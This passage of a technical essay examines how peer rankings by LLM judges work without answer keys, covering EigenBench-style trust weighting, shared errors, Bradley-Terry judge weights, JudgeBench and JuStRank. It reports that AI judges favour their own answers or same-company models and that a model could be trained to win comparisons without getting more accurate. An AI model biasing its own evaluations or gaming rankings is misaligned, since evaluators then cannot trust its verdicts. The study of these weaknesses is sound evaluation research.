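| 5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 0.0735 | 4 |
| 6 | DeepSeek V3 | 68.4% | 0.0706 | 6 |
| 7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.6% | 0.0679 | 9 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 0.0717 | 5 |
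| 9 | Llama 4 Scout | 57.2% | 0.0686 | 7 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 51.5% | 0.0651 | 11 |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5% | 0.0660 | 10 |
| 12 | Qwen2.5 72B | 49.0% | 0.0627 | 12 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7% | 0.0595 | 13 |
| 14 | GPT-4o Mini | 40.2% | 0.0531 | 14 |
| 15 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 0.0481 | 15 |

The peer ranking and the true ranking disagree on 12 of the 105 pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is 1 − 24/105, or 0.77. A random order would come this close to the true ranking about once in 200,000 tries.

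All 12 wrongly ordered pairs are among the top 11 models. The method placed the four weakest models correctly, which accounts for 50 of the 105 pairs. On the other 55 pairs, tau is 1 − 24/55, or 0.56, so the ranking is less precise among the stronger models. Five of the wrong pairs involve Kimi K2, which ranked below Llama 4 Scout even though Scout is nearly 19 percentage points less accurate.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in prompts and settings between the test and the leaderboard that supplies the true order, rather than flaws in the method. It would be fairer to compare the method's ranking with the candidates' accuracy on the answers they gave during the test.

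The test strongly supports the claim that the judges' verdicts contained information about accuracy, but it is only weak evidence that weighting the judges helped. The weights range from 0.048 to 0.076, compared with 0.067 for each judge under equal weighting, so the top judge counts only about 1.6 times as much as the bottom one. Switching from equal weights to these shifts only 4.5% of the total weight between judges. A plain average of the same matrix would therefore probably give almost the same ranking, perhaps with a few close neighbors swapped.

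### What happens when every judge has the key

Chang and colleagues left the correct answers out of the prompt so that each judge's lens would reflect its competence as a judge. They argue that if the judges were given the answers, all the lenses would be identical and the method would only reproduce the models' known performance.

The second part of the argument follows from the equation for *t*. Suppose every judge obeys the key, so that every row of the trust matrix is the same list *a*. Then

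*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*a*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ Σᵢ *t*ᵢ = *a*ⱼ,

because the weights add up to 1. The scores equal *a* no matter which judges have the most weight.

If the judges in the three-model example all had the row (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the plain average and the final scores would both equal that row. Giving all the weight to C, the weakest candidate, would produce the same result. The program would finish after one round.

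The list *a* adds nothing to what the key provides. Suppose two candidates have accuracies of 80% and 60%, and only the first is right on 32% of questions and only the second on 12%. If the judges treat the other 56% as ties, split evenly, each judge's row is (0.32 + 0.28, 0.12 + 0.28), or (0.60, 0.40). These numbers aren't accuracies, but they depend only on the gap between the two accuracies. A program that compares letters could calculate them without judges.

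The test was meant to find out whether the method might work for traits that have no answer key. Showing the judges a key would also have defeated that purpose, because judges that followed it would have produced a nearly perfect ranking regardless of what they knew.

Giving every judge the answer key would also undermine other ways of weighting judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the comparisons to estimate how sharply each judge distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones, so a model can count as a good judge even if it is a poor candidate. *The Metanym Game* (2026) weights each judge on factual questions by how much the other judges agree with it. If every judge followed the same key, they would all appear to distinguish candidates equally sharply and would agree completely, so neither method could separate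 knowledgeable judges from ignorant ones.

A constitution is also a shared standard, but it leaves judges room to disagree. Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures and judge kindness by the same written criteria. The fitted lenses still differed, ranging roughly from secular figures such as Richard Feynman and Lenin to religious ones such as Pope Francis. When one of the two answers is right, giving judges the letter of the correct option leaves them no room to disagree.

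### Judges that do not follow the key

The derivation assumes that every judge grades by the answer key, but some judges grade by their own answer when it contradicts the key, and such contradictions would be common on questions as hard as GPQA's.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured how much judges still differ when they have the correct answer. They gave 12 judges, built on 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. Eight had special training for the task. The table shows how often the least and most accurate judges chose the right response.

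| Questions | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 66.8% to 94.3% | 90.4% to 98.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 59.0% to 82.2% | 78.3% to 96.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 46.1% to 68.2% | 73.4% to 94.7% |

Giving the judges the answer key made all of them more accurate on GPQA, but the gap between the best and the worst only narrowed from 22 to 21 percentage points. On mathematics, the gap narrowed from 28 points to 8. So the lenses wouldn't necessarily have been identical if Chang and colleagues had supplied the key.

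However, the remaining differences between judges would no longer measure knowledge of science. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 59.6% of the GPQA questions by itself, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 46.1%. With the correct answer in the prompt, the DeepSeek model chose the right response 73.4% of the time and the Qwen2.5 model 92.8%. Their task was then to recognize which response matched the answer and to accept that the answer was correct. When the candidates' answers are single letters, recognizing a match is trivial, so the remaining differences would mostly measure how readily judges accept the answer they are given.

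Weighting by *t* wouldn't correct for this, because *t* depends on how well a model answers questions, not on how well it follows a key. If a model answered well but often overrode the key, its verdicts would still get a large weight. The ranking might be accurate anyway, because most verdicts would follow the key, but the lenses wouldn't show which model to trust when there is no key.

### Pairs of wrong answers

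Even a judge that always follows the answer key sometimes can't use it to rank two answers. If the correct option is A and the candidates chose B and C, the key shows that both are wrong but not which is better. Unless the prompt allows a tie, the judge has to choose one, and different judges may choose differently.

The size of this problem depends on how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the other 40% of cases, the two answers differ but are both wrong, so an answer key doesn't show which is better.

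Suppose two candidates each answer 60% of questions correctly, which is about the average for the 15 models in the GPQA test, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 16% of questions, and they give different wrong answers on 40% of those, or 6.4% of the total. Exactly one is right on 48%. The judge therefore has to compare different answers on 54.4% of questions. In about one in eight of those comparisons, both answers are wrong, so the answer key can't decide between them. The true share could well be higher, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

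These leftover comparisons could make the judges' rows differ. But a judge's preference between two wrong answers provides no information about accuracy as GPQA measures it, and may only show that the judge would have made the same mistake. Recording all such pairs as ties would remove this effect and return the result to the known order.

### What the weights measure without the key

A judge comparing two responses for kindness can read both in full, but in the GPQA test it saw only two letters, with no reasoning to examine. The obvious way to choose between them is to solve the question and pick the letter that matches. Each judge had also answered the same questions as a candidate and would often reach the same answer again, so it may have been picking its own answer whenever that was one of the two.

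The solve-and-compare model by Chen and colleagues shows what this would mean for the premise that better candidates are better judges. Take a judge that solves a share *c* of four-option questions and makes its mistakes evenly. It has to choose between a right letter and a wrong one. With probability *c* its own answer is the right letter, and with probability (1 − *c*)/3 it is the wrong one on offer. Otherwise, its answer is neither, and it guesses. It therefore chooses correctly with probability

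*c* + (1 − *c*)/3 = (1 + 2*c*)/3.

This comes to 89% for Grok 3 Mini, which has an accuracy of 84%, and 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has an accuracy of 31%. The second figure is barely better than a coin toss. If judges behave like this, the premise is true by construction on GPQA, because solving and judging are the same task. The test then provides little support for the premise when the trait is kindness, because a model could easily be kind without being good at recognizing kindness, or the reverse.

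A model's ability to judge answers is less closely tied to its ability to solve the problems when it can see the candidates' reasoning. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared how accurately Llama, Gemma and Qwen models solved problems with how accurately they judged answers. The correlations were 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming, so the premise that better solvers are better judges holds well on average.

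A model can be better than another at solving questions but worse at judging answers. In the tests by Sun, Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved more GPQA questions than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but was the worse judge even when not shown the correct answer, scoring 46.1% against 56.3%. It chose the wrong response for nearly half the questions it could solve. Across the 12 judges, the correlation between solving and judging on GPQA works out at about 0.58. Weighting a judge by its score as a candidate would give some of these models too much influence.

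If the judges do choose their own letters, the score *t* in the GPQA test measures how often other models agree with a candidate, giving more weight to models that others often agree with. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) proves that the pattern of agreement among classifiers is enough to rank them by balanced accuracy if their errors are independent. But *The Metanym Game* notes that when judges are weighted by agreement, a misunderstanding they share looks like the truth.

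Kim and colleagues used a single model as the judge, with its own answers as the key for grading other models. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, rejecting their correct answers when these differed from its own. A peer ranking could likewise underrate a candidate that is right where most of its peers are wrong. This might explain Kimi K2's low position, though we can't tell from the scores alone.

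An evaluator can check how much the judging adds. Each model's own answers are already on record, so the evaluator can take the comparisons in which one of the two letters is the judge's own answer and count how often the judge chose it. The evaluator can also build a second matrix from how often each pair of models gave the same answer, which needs no judge calls. If this matrix produces the same ranking, the judges' verdicts have added nothing.

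Leaving out comparisons that include the judge's own submission would stop it from voting for itself, but a judge that answered "B" would still favor other candidates that answered "B".

The prompt also has to include the text of the options, not just their letters. Chen and colleagues left the text out of an early version of their experiment. The judge couldn't assess an answer from its letter alone, so the scores couldn't depend on the quality of the answer, and the judge wrongly appeared unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

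### When showing the key is still right

If the evaluator has a reliable key and wants to know which model is most accurate, a peer ranking is the wrong method. Grading every answer in the GPQA test against the key would take 15 × 448 = 6,720 checks, and a simple program can do them all if the answers are letters. For written answers, one reference-guided judge can compare them with the key once the evaluator has checked the judge on a sample. Grading this way gives an accuracy for each candidate. The scores in *t* are only relative, so they would look much the same whether all the models were excellent or all were poor.

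The key can also be useful in a peer ranking of something other than correctness. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which model explains the seasons most clearly to a ten-year-old. A judge that wrongly attributes summer to the Earth being closest to the Sun might mark down a clear and correct explanation. Giving every judge the same short statement of the facts should prevent this while still allowing their verdicts on clarity to differ. Each comparison should then be between two correct explanations. Otherwise, the facts will decide many of the verdicts, and the rows will become more alike because they reflect correctness rather than clarity.

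If a ranking is meant to draw on the judges' own knowledge, no judge's prompt should contain the answer key or anything that reveals it, such as a worked solution or a note on which candidate was right. The evaluator can still use the key after the judging, as Chang and colleagues did when they compared their ranking with the true one.

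## When a peer ranking without labels matches the true order

A ranking made without labels, such as the one *EigenBench* produced for GPQA, can come close to the true order of the candidates. Judges can put candidates in the right order while knowing very few of the answers, so a close match doesn't show that they could tell right answers from wrong ones. A group of fairly capable judges can also put the best candidate last.

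An evaluator choosing a model to deploy may need only the order of the models, but one who wants the same judges to mark individual answers needs evidence that their individual verdicts are correct.

### Five benchmarks ranked without their answer keys

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ranked models on five benchmarks without showing the judge the correct answers, then compared each ranking with the models' order by accuracy. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the candidates had to write out their answers. The judge saw two answers to the same question and picked the one it was more confident was correct. A Bradley-Terry model then converted these verdicts into a strength score for each candidate. A single model did all the judging in each run, so this was not a peer ranking, but it shows what a judge with a known level of knowledge can contribute.

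The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Questions | Candidates | Comparisons (approx.) | Pairs of candidates in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 4 of 45 (8.9%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7.4%) |
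| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 6 of 78 (7.7%) |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

Spearman's correlation with the accuracy ranking was above 0.9 on the first four. The researchers had dropped candidates whose accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, which makes the ranking easier. Putting these back on GSM8K raised the number of candidates from 27 to 41 but lowered Kendall's tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

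On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of the questions but still put 80% of the pairs in the right order. When it graded the answers one at a time, also without a reference, it misordered 38.2% of the pairs (21 of 55).

Comparing answers doesn't always work better than grading them directly. Averaged over the five benchmarks, gpt-oss-20b had a tau of 0.79 when it compared answers and 0.76 when it graded them directly. OpenAI's o3, a stronger judge, had a tau of 0.82 when comparing and 0.85 when grading. The formats differed most on SimpleQA.

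| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau from comparisons | Tau from direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

(A tau of 0.56 means 12 wrong pairs, one more than the 20% that the paper reports elsewhere.)

Comparison beat direct grading for three of the four weak judges, but part of the advantage may come from how the researchers treated unanswered questions. Some candidates, especially the Claude models, often declined to answer. The true ranking used accuracy on attempted questions only, and the comparisons left out pairs with an unattempted answer. The direct grader had to recognize unattempted answers itself. Phi-4 labeled 76.7% of them incorrect, which lowered the rank of models that often declined and explains its negative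 tau.

Gemma did better at direct grading, where its ranking was fairly good even though its individual verdicts were close to useless. It accepted 91.3% of the attempted answers, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weaker candidates. It marked 7.6% to 21.6% of answers incorrect for the three least accurate candidates and only 1.2% to 2.2% for the three most accurate. The least accurate three were right on no more than about 11% of the questions they attempted, so Gemma must have accepted most of their wrong answers.

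### How a judge can rank answers it cannot check

A ranking combines many verdicts, so it can be correct even when individual verdicts are unreliable. Suppose a judge picks the stronger model's answer 55% of the time. The SimpleQA test had about 180 comparisons for each pair of candidates. With that many independent verdicts, the judge would favor the stronger model overall about 90% of the time. With 400, it would do so about 97% of the time.

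That small advantage doesn't have to come from knowing the answers. In about 58% of the comparisons by Remeli and Hardt, both answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge could not choose between them on correctness. When the researchers ranked the models from these pairs alone, tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68. The more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other.

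One reason is a fault that the researchers call *echo*. A model gives its final answer but then keeps writing, either repeating a phrase or inventing new questions and answering them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a detector found echo in 97.8% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and in none of GPT-4o's. Answers with echo were less likely to be correct, and judges rated them less favorably.

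To check whether echo itself affected the verdicts, the researchers added it to answers that had none. In 500 pairs, they repeated the question and answer three times at the end of one answer. The judge, o3, originally preferred the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% with echo in the first answer and rose to 81% with echo in the second. When exactly one answer was correct, moving the echo from one answer to the other made a difference of only 7 points, which could be chance. With 108 such pairs, the margin of error extends to 21 points, so a moderate effect is still possible.

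Echo helps a judge only while weak models echo more than strong ones. If a developer trained a model to stop cleanly without making its answers more accurate, the model would probably rise in the ranking. The study didn't test models optimized to win comparisons.

Judges may also rank models correctly by responding to writing style. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models judge pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. When exactly one solution was correct, Mixtral 8x7B picked it only 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, but it was good at identifying which of two models was more accurate overall. The judges tended to choose the better model's solution even when it was wrong. They also often kept their verdicts after the researchers swapped the solutions' final results or masked the numbers, which suggests that they were responding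 to how the solutions were written. A judge that prefers answers written like a strong model's can rank models reasonably well, but it fails on questions that the strong model gets wrong.

### What two-level scores can establish

The evidence so far comes from particular benchmarks. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* when scores given without labels can, in principle, determine the true ranking. They call a ranking *identifiable* if, with unlimited data, only one order of the candidates is compatible with the scores.

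With two levels, such as correct and incorrect, the conditions are fairly mild. Let *p* be a candidate's true accuracy, *S* the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge then accepts this share of the candidate's answers:

*F* + *p*(*S* − *F*).

If *S* and *F* are the same for every candidate and *S* is larger than *F*, a more accurate candidate always has a higher acceptance rate, so the order is right no matter how weak the judge is. Vossler and colleagues show that this still works if each judge treats its own answers differently from everyone else's, provided there are at least two such judges and four candidates.

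The candidates' actual accuracies remain unknown. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of one candidate's answers and 70% of another's. If *S* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.5, their accuracies are 75% and 50%. If *S* is 0.85 and *F* is 0.1, they are about 93% and 80%. Both pairs of accuracies fit the same scores, and adding more judges of this kind wouldn't settle which pair is right.

The result also assumes unlimited data. If *S* − *F* (Youden's *J*) is only 0.05, a 10-point gap in accuracy becomes a half-point gap in the judge's scores. With 500 questions, the sampling error of that smaller gap could easily be two or three points. This may be why gpt-oss-20b did so badly at direct grading on SimpleQA, although its error rates may also have differed between candidates.

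When answers are marked on a scale with three or more levels, even unlimited data may not determine the true order of the candidates. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers from each of two candidates on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks given (number of 1s, 2s and 3s) | 30, 60, 10 | 46, 24, 30 |
| True average if every mark is right | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| True marks if the judge gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2 | 15, 75, 10 | 40, 30, 30 |
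| True average in that case | 1.95 | 1.90 |

B is better if the judge is perfect, and A is better if the judge is slightly harsh on middling answers. The marks don't show which is the case, even though the judge treats both candidates alike. A large enough difference between the candidates would remove the doubt, as would outside knowledge of how the judge errs. Vossler and colleagues express such knowledge as a range of assumptions and check how the ranking changes across them.

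This problem affects the many peer rankings that use 5- or 10-point scales. Replacing the scale with several yes-or-no questions only partly solves it, because each question can give a valid ranking, but adding the results into a total still requires the judge's error rates. The theorems are about scores for single answers, so they don't directly cover Bradley-Terry rankings, which rely on stronger assumptions about how judges choose.

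### Estimating which judges to trust

To give better judges more weight without using labels, the evaluator has to infer their quality from the verdicts themselves.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* does this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that judge *k* prefers candidate *i* to candidate *j* is

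1/(1 + exp(−*γ*ₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))),

where *s* is a candidate's quality and *γ*ₖ is the judge's *discrimination*. A fitting program looks for the qualities and discriminations that make all the verdicts together most likely. A judge whose verdicts consistently follow the fitted order gets a high *γ*, and one whose verdicts look random gets a *γ* near zero, so its verdicts barely affect the result.

In one test with eight judges, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a *γ* of 3.511 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had 0.046. Under the statistical model, when two candidates differ by one unit of quality, the Kimi judge should prefer the better one 97% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51% of the time. The researchers had identified Kimi as a strong judge beforehand, so its high estimate is at least plausible.

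On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, the weighting also raised Spearman's correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, which matched the human consensus at the time. But the paper cautions that *γ* measures how well a judge follows the fitted ranking, not how often it is correct. The model also assumes that judges make their errors independently. If most of them share a mistake, the fitted order will reflect it, and the judges that avoid it will look unreliable.

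*PICO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) weights judges by a rule closer to *EigenBench*'s. It searches for the weights that correlate most strongly with the scores the same models receive as candidates. It also repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring judge until 60% of the judges are gone.

The first experiment tested whether better models are better judges by setting the weights by hand from the human ranking. Giving the best models the most weight produced a tau of 0.56 to 0.60 with that ranking, depending on the dataset. Equal weights produced 0.54 to 0.58, and giving the worst models the most weight produced 0.50 to 0.52. The premise held, but the weighting made little difference. The learned weights did much better, at 0.68 to 0.77, so most of the gain must come from something other than favoring stronger models in proportion to their rank.

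The standard was human preference, which is not the same as accuracy. The human ranking had a tau of only 0.37 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 0.15 with those on GSM8K. A peer ranking that matched people's preferences perfectly could still be a poor guide to which model gets the most answers right.

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, tested a simpler method, earlier called PeerRank. Twelve models marked one another's answers from 1 to 10, and each model's score was the plain average of its peers' marks, excluding its own. Spearman's correlation between this score and accuracy was 0.88 on 264 TruthfulQA questions and 0.76 on 611 GSM8K problems. The GSM8K correlation was lower perhaps partly because most of the models were close to the maximum. So a plain average can work well when most of the judges are capable.

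The same models also wrote 420 questions and marked the answers, but the evidence there is weaker. On 540 of these answers, the peers' marks had a correlation of only 0.52 with a human annotator's. Converting the marks into chess-style ratings also changed some positions, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.76 between the two rankings. A good result on a labeled benchmark therefore doesn't establish that the ranking is equally good on the questions the evaluator cares about.

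### A better model outvoted by four others

All of these methods can fail when a majority of the judges share errors. Suppose four models always give the same answers and are right on 70 of 100 questions, while a fifth model is right on 90. All five models are right on 60 questions. On the other 40, the fifth model disagrees with the four. It is right on 30 of these, and they are right on 10.

With labels, the fifth model beats each of the others by 30 to 10. Now suppose the judges have no labels and each picks the answer that matches its own. The four models then outvote the fifth by four to one on all 40 questions, including the 30 they get wrong.

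Weighting judges by peer trust doesn't help. To build a trust matrix, each judge divides 100 points between the two candidates in every pair, one point per question, and splits the point when their answers are the same. When one of the four models is compared with the fifth, it gets 70 points from a judge in its own group (40 wins plus half of 60 ties) and 30 from the fifth model. Each judge's row in the matrix is the points it gave each candidate over all ten pairs, divided by the total of 1,000.

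| Judge | Trust in each of the four | Trust in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| The fifth | 0.18 | 0.28 |

If *e* is the fifth model's final weight, it must satisfy *e* = 0.12(1 − *e*) + 0.28*e*, which gives *e* = 1/7.

| Candidate | Correct answers | Plain average of the judges | Weighted by peer trust | Judges that follow the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 70 | 0.212 | 0.214 | 0.190 |
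| The fifth | 90 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.240 |

The weighting makes the result slightly worse because it takes weight from the judge that was right most often. The fifth model would come first only if it held more than half the total weight. Even if it started with all the weight, its share would drop to 0.28 after one round and then settle at 1/7.

The other methods fail for similar reasons. In the judge-aware model, the fifth model's verdicts contradict the order that the other four support, so its *γ* would be as close to zero as the program allows. In *PICO*, only other models review a model's answers, so the fifth model would win no comparisons and would be the first judge removed. Counting the four identical models as a single judge would be fairer but would produce a one-to-one tie. Labels for even a small sample of the 40 disputed questions would probably break that tie, which the verdicts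 alone can't do.

The example is consistent with the result for two-level scores because these judges treat the candidates differently. If they graded answers one at a time, each of the four would accept all of its group's answers, right or wrong, but only 60 of the fifth model's 90 correct answers and none of its 10 wrong ones.

The majority vote can be wrong even though real models don't share every answer. Suppose the best candidate answers a question correctly and a weaker one gets it wrong. A judge votes for the wrong answer if it made the same mistake, votes for the right answer if it knows it, and otherwise guesses. Kim and colleagues found that two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. At that rate, the vote tends to go the wrong way once more than about 62.5% of the judges get the question wrong, because at that point the share who made the same mistake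 (0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375) equals the share who know the right answer. Few questions in an ordinary benchmark are that hard for the whole group. But a model that is well ahead of its peers will often lead because it answers such questions correctly, so a peer ranking is probably least reliable at the top.

### How much do judges share their errors?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. That sounds small, but it greatly reduces what the extra judges add. A standard formula says that *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* provide as much information as

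*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For ten judges this comes to 10/2.89, or about 3.5, which is the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth about 4.6, and no number of them would be worth 5.

Ignoring the correlation between judges' errors makes a ranking look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation treated those errors as independent.

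Using better judges may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer, or share an architecture. Dropping the weakest judges, as *PICO* does, removes some random error but may leave judges whose mistakes are more alike.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested its dedicated judging model, Jev, and the three general-purpose models on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other answers that people had rated on a scale. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On one set of assistant replies, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels.

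The general-purpose judges also repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. Some of these may not have been real errors, because human raters disagreed with each other on most of the items that had several raters. Either way, a ranking based on these judges would mostly reflect their shared view.

### Self-preference and repeated mistakes

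Self-preference appears in peer rankings too. Most of the models that Margalit and colleagues tested rated their own answers higher than their peers rated them. On TruthfulQA, the self-assigned ratings correlated less well with accuracy (0.54) than the peers' ratings did (0.90).

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much self-preference remains after accounting for judges that repeat their own mistakes. On questions where the judge's answer was wrong or worse than another model's, they measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also failed the question. If the judge favors its own work, it should choose its own bad answer more often than the third model's.

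The difference was usually small. On MMLU questions it had answered incorrectly, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer a 35.5% chance of winning, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, including reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

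The remaining self-preference seems to be real. Seven of the 11 judges tested on MMLU still favored their own answers significantly, and Qwen2.5-72B did so by 19.3 points. Larger models tended to be more biased. The judges were mostly models from 2024 and earlier, and other language models decided which answer was better on the more subjective tasks, so the exact share could differ for current models.

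For a peer ranking, the remaining bias may matter less than the shared mistakes. When Remeli and Hardt corrected for judges' preference for their own model family, the rankings changed little. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models rank one another's answers, then combined the results into the order that differed least from the individual rankings. This consensus stayed close to human preferences even when it included the models' rankings of themselves. But all six models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and such a consensus would still match the four models in the example.

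Leaving out each model's votes for itself takes no extra work and is a sensible default, though a model can still improve its own position by marking its rivals down. Models from one company may also favor one another. When eight models evaluated each other on mathematics and programming in *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI models gave each other higher scores. Vossler and colleagues therefore don't let a model judge any member of its own family. This should also remove some of the shared errors, but not those common to models from different companies.

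## Using held-back labels to test judges and correct their scores

Evaluators can use a fairly small set of held-back labels to answer questions that the judges' verdicts leave open, such as which judge to use and how far off its scores are.

### JudgeBench and single verdicts

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can tell a correct answer from a wrong one on hard questions. The team used exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o answered each question several times. If it gave both correct and wrong answers, the team paired a correct one with a wrong one. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

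One model wrote both answers, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing a stronger model's style. The mistakes also tend to be subtle, since GPT-4o could sometimes solve the problem. One example is finding the capacity of a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. The correct answer is 0.5 bits, which accounts for the noise in the output. Treating the whole output as signal gives the wrong answer, 0.79 bits.

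The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its choice changes with the order. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 0%, and one that picks at random each time scores about 25%.

In the original results, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to answer the question first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 80.9%. Overall, models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, but this varied widely by subject. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, it solved 58.9% of the problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly.

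Newer judges do much better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests from March and April 2026. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later reported 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort. Both studies scored one verdict per pair, which is easier than the original rule. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the test by Norman and colleagues, 10 points more than in the original, so the easier rule may explain some of the gain, but most of it must be real.

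With 350 pairs, a score of 93% has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so JudgeBench can no longer reliably distinguish between the best judges. An evaluator can rebuild it with answers from a newer model, but the rebuilt test is unfair to the model that wrote them. When Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

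A judge that scores well on JudgeBench also may not score well on other material. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues tested three judges on 200 general responses that people had checked for false statements. GPT-5.4, which scored 90.9% on JudgeBench, agreed with only 56% of the human labels when it had no reference, although its average stated confidence was 96%.

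### JuStRank and whole rankings

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well judges rank candidates. Each judge scored the responses of 63 candidates to 500 instructions. The researchers combined each judge's scores into a ranking and used Kendall's tau to compare it with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They tested 48 judges: ten language models with four prompt formats each, and eight *reward models*, which are trained to output a quality score.

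The best judge was Qwen2.5-72B, with a tau of 0.83 when it rated responses on a five-step scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The prompt format mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score usually worked better than asking the judge to compare each response with one from a fixed *anchor* model.

The choice of anchor also affects how closely the judge's ranking matches the human one. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau with the human ranking was 0.19 lower for the worst anchor than for the best. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. When nearly every candidate loses to the anchor, the results give little information about which candidate is better.

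The votes behind the JuStRank standard came from different conversations than the ones the judges scored. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided this mismatch by having five recent judges grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that already had a human vote. The nine candidates make 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
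|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

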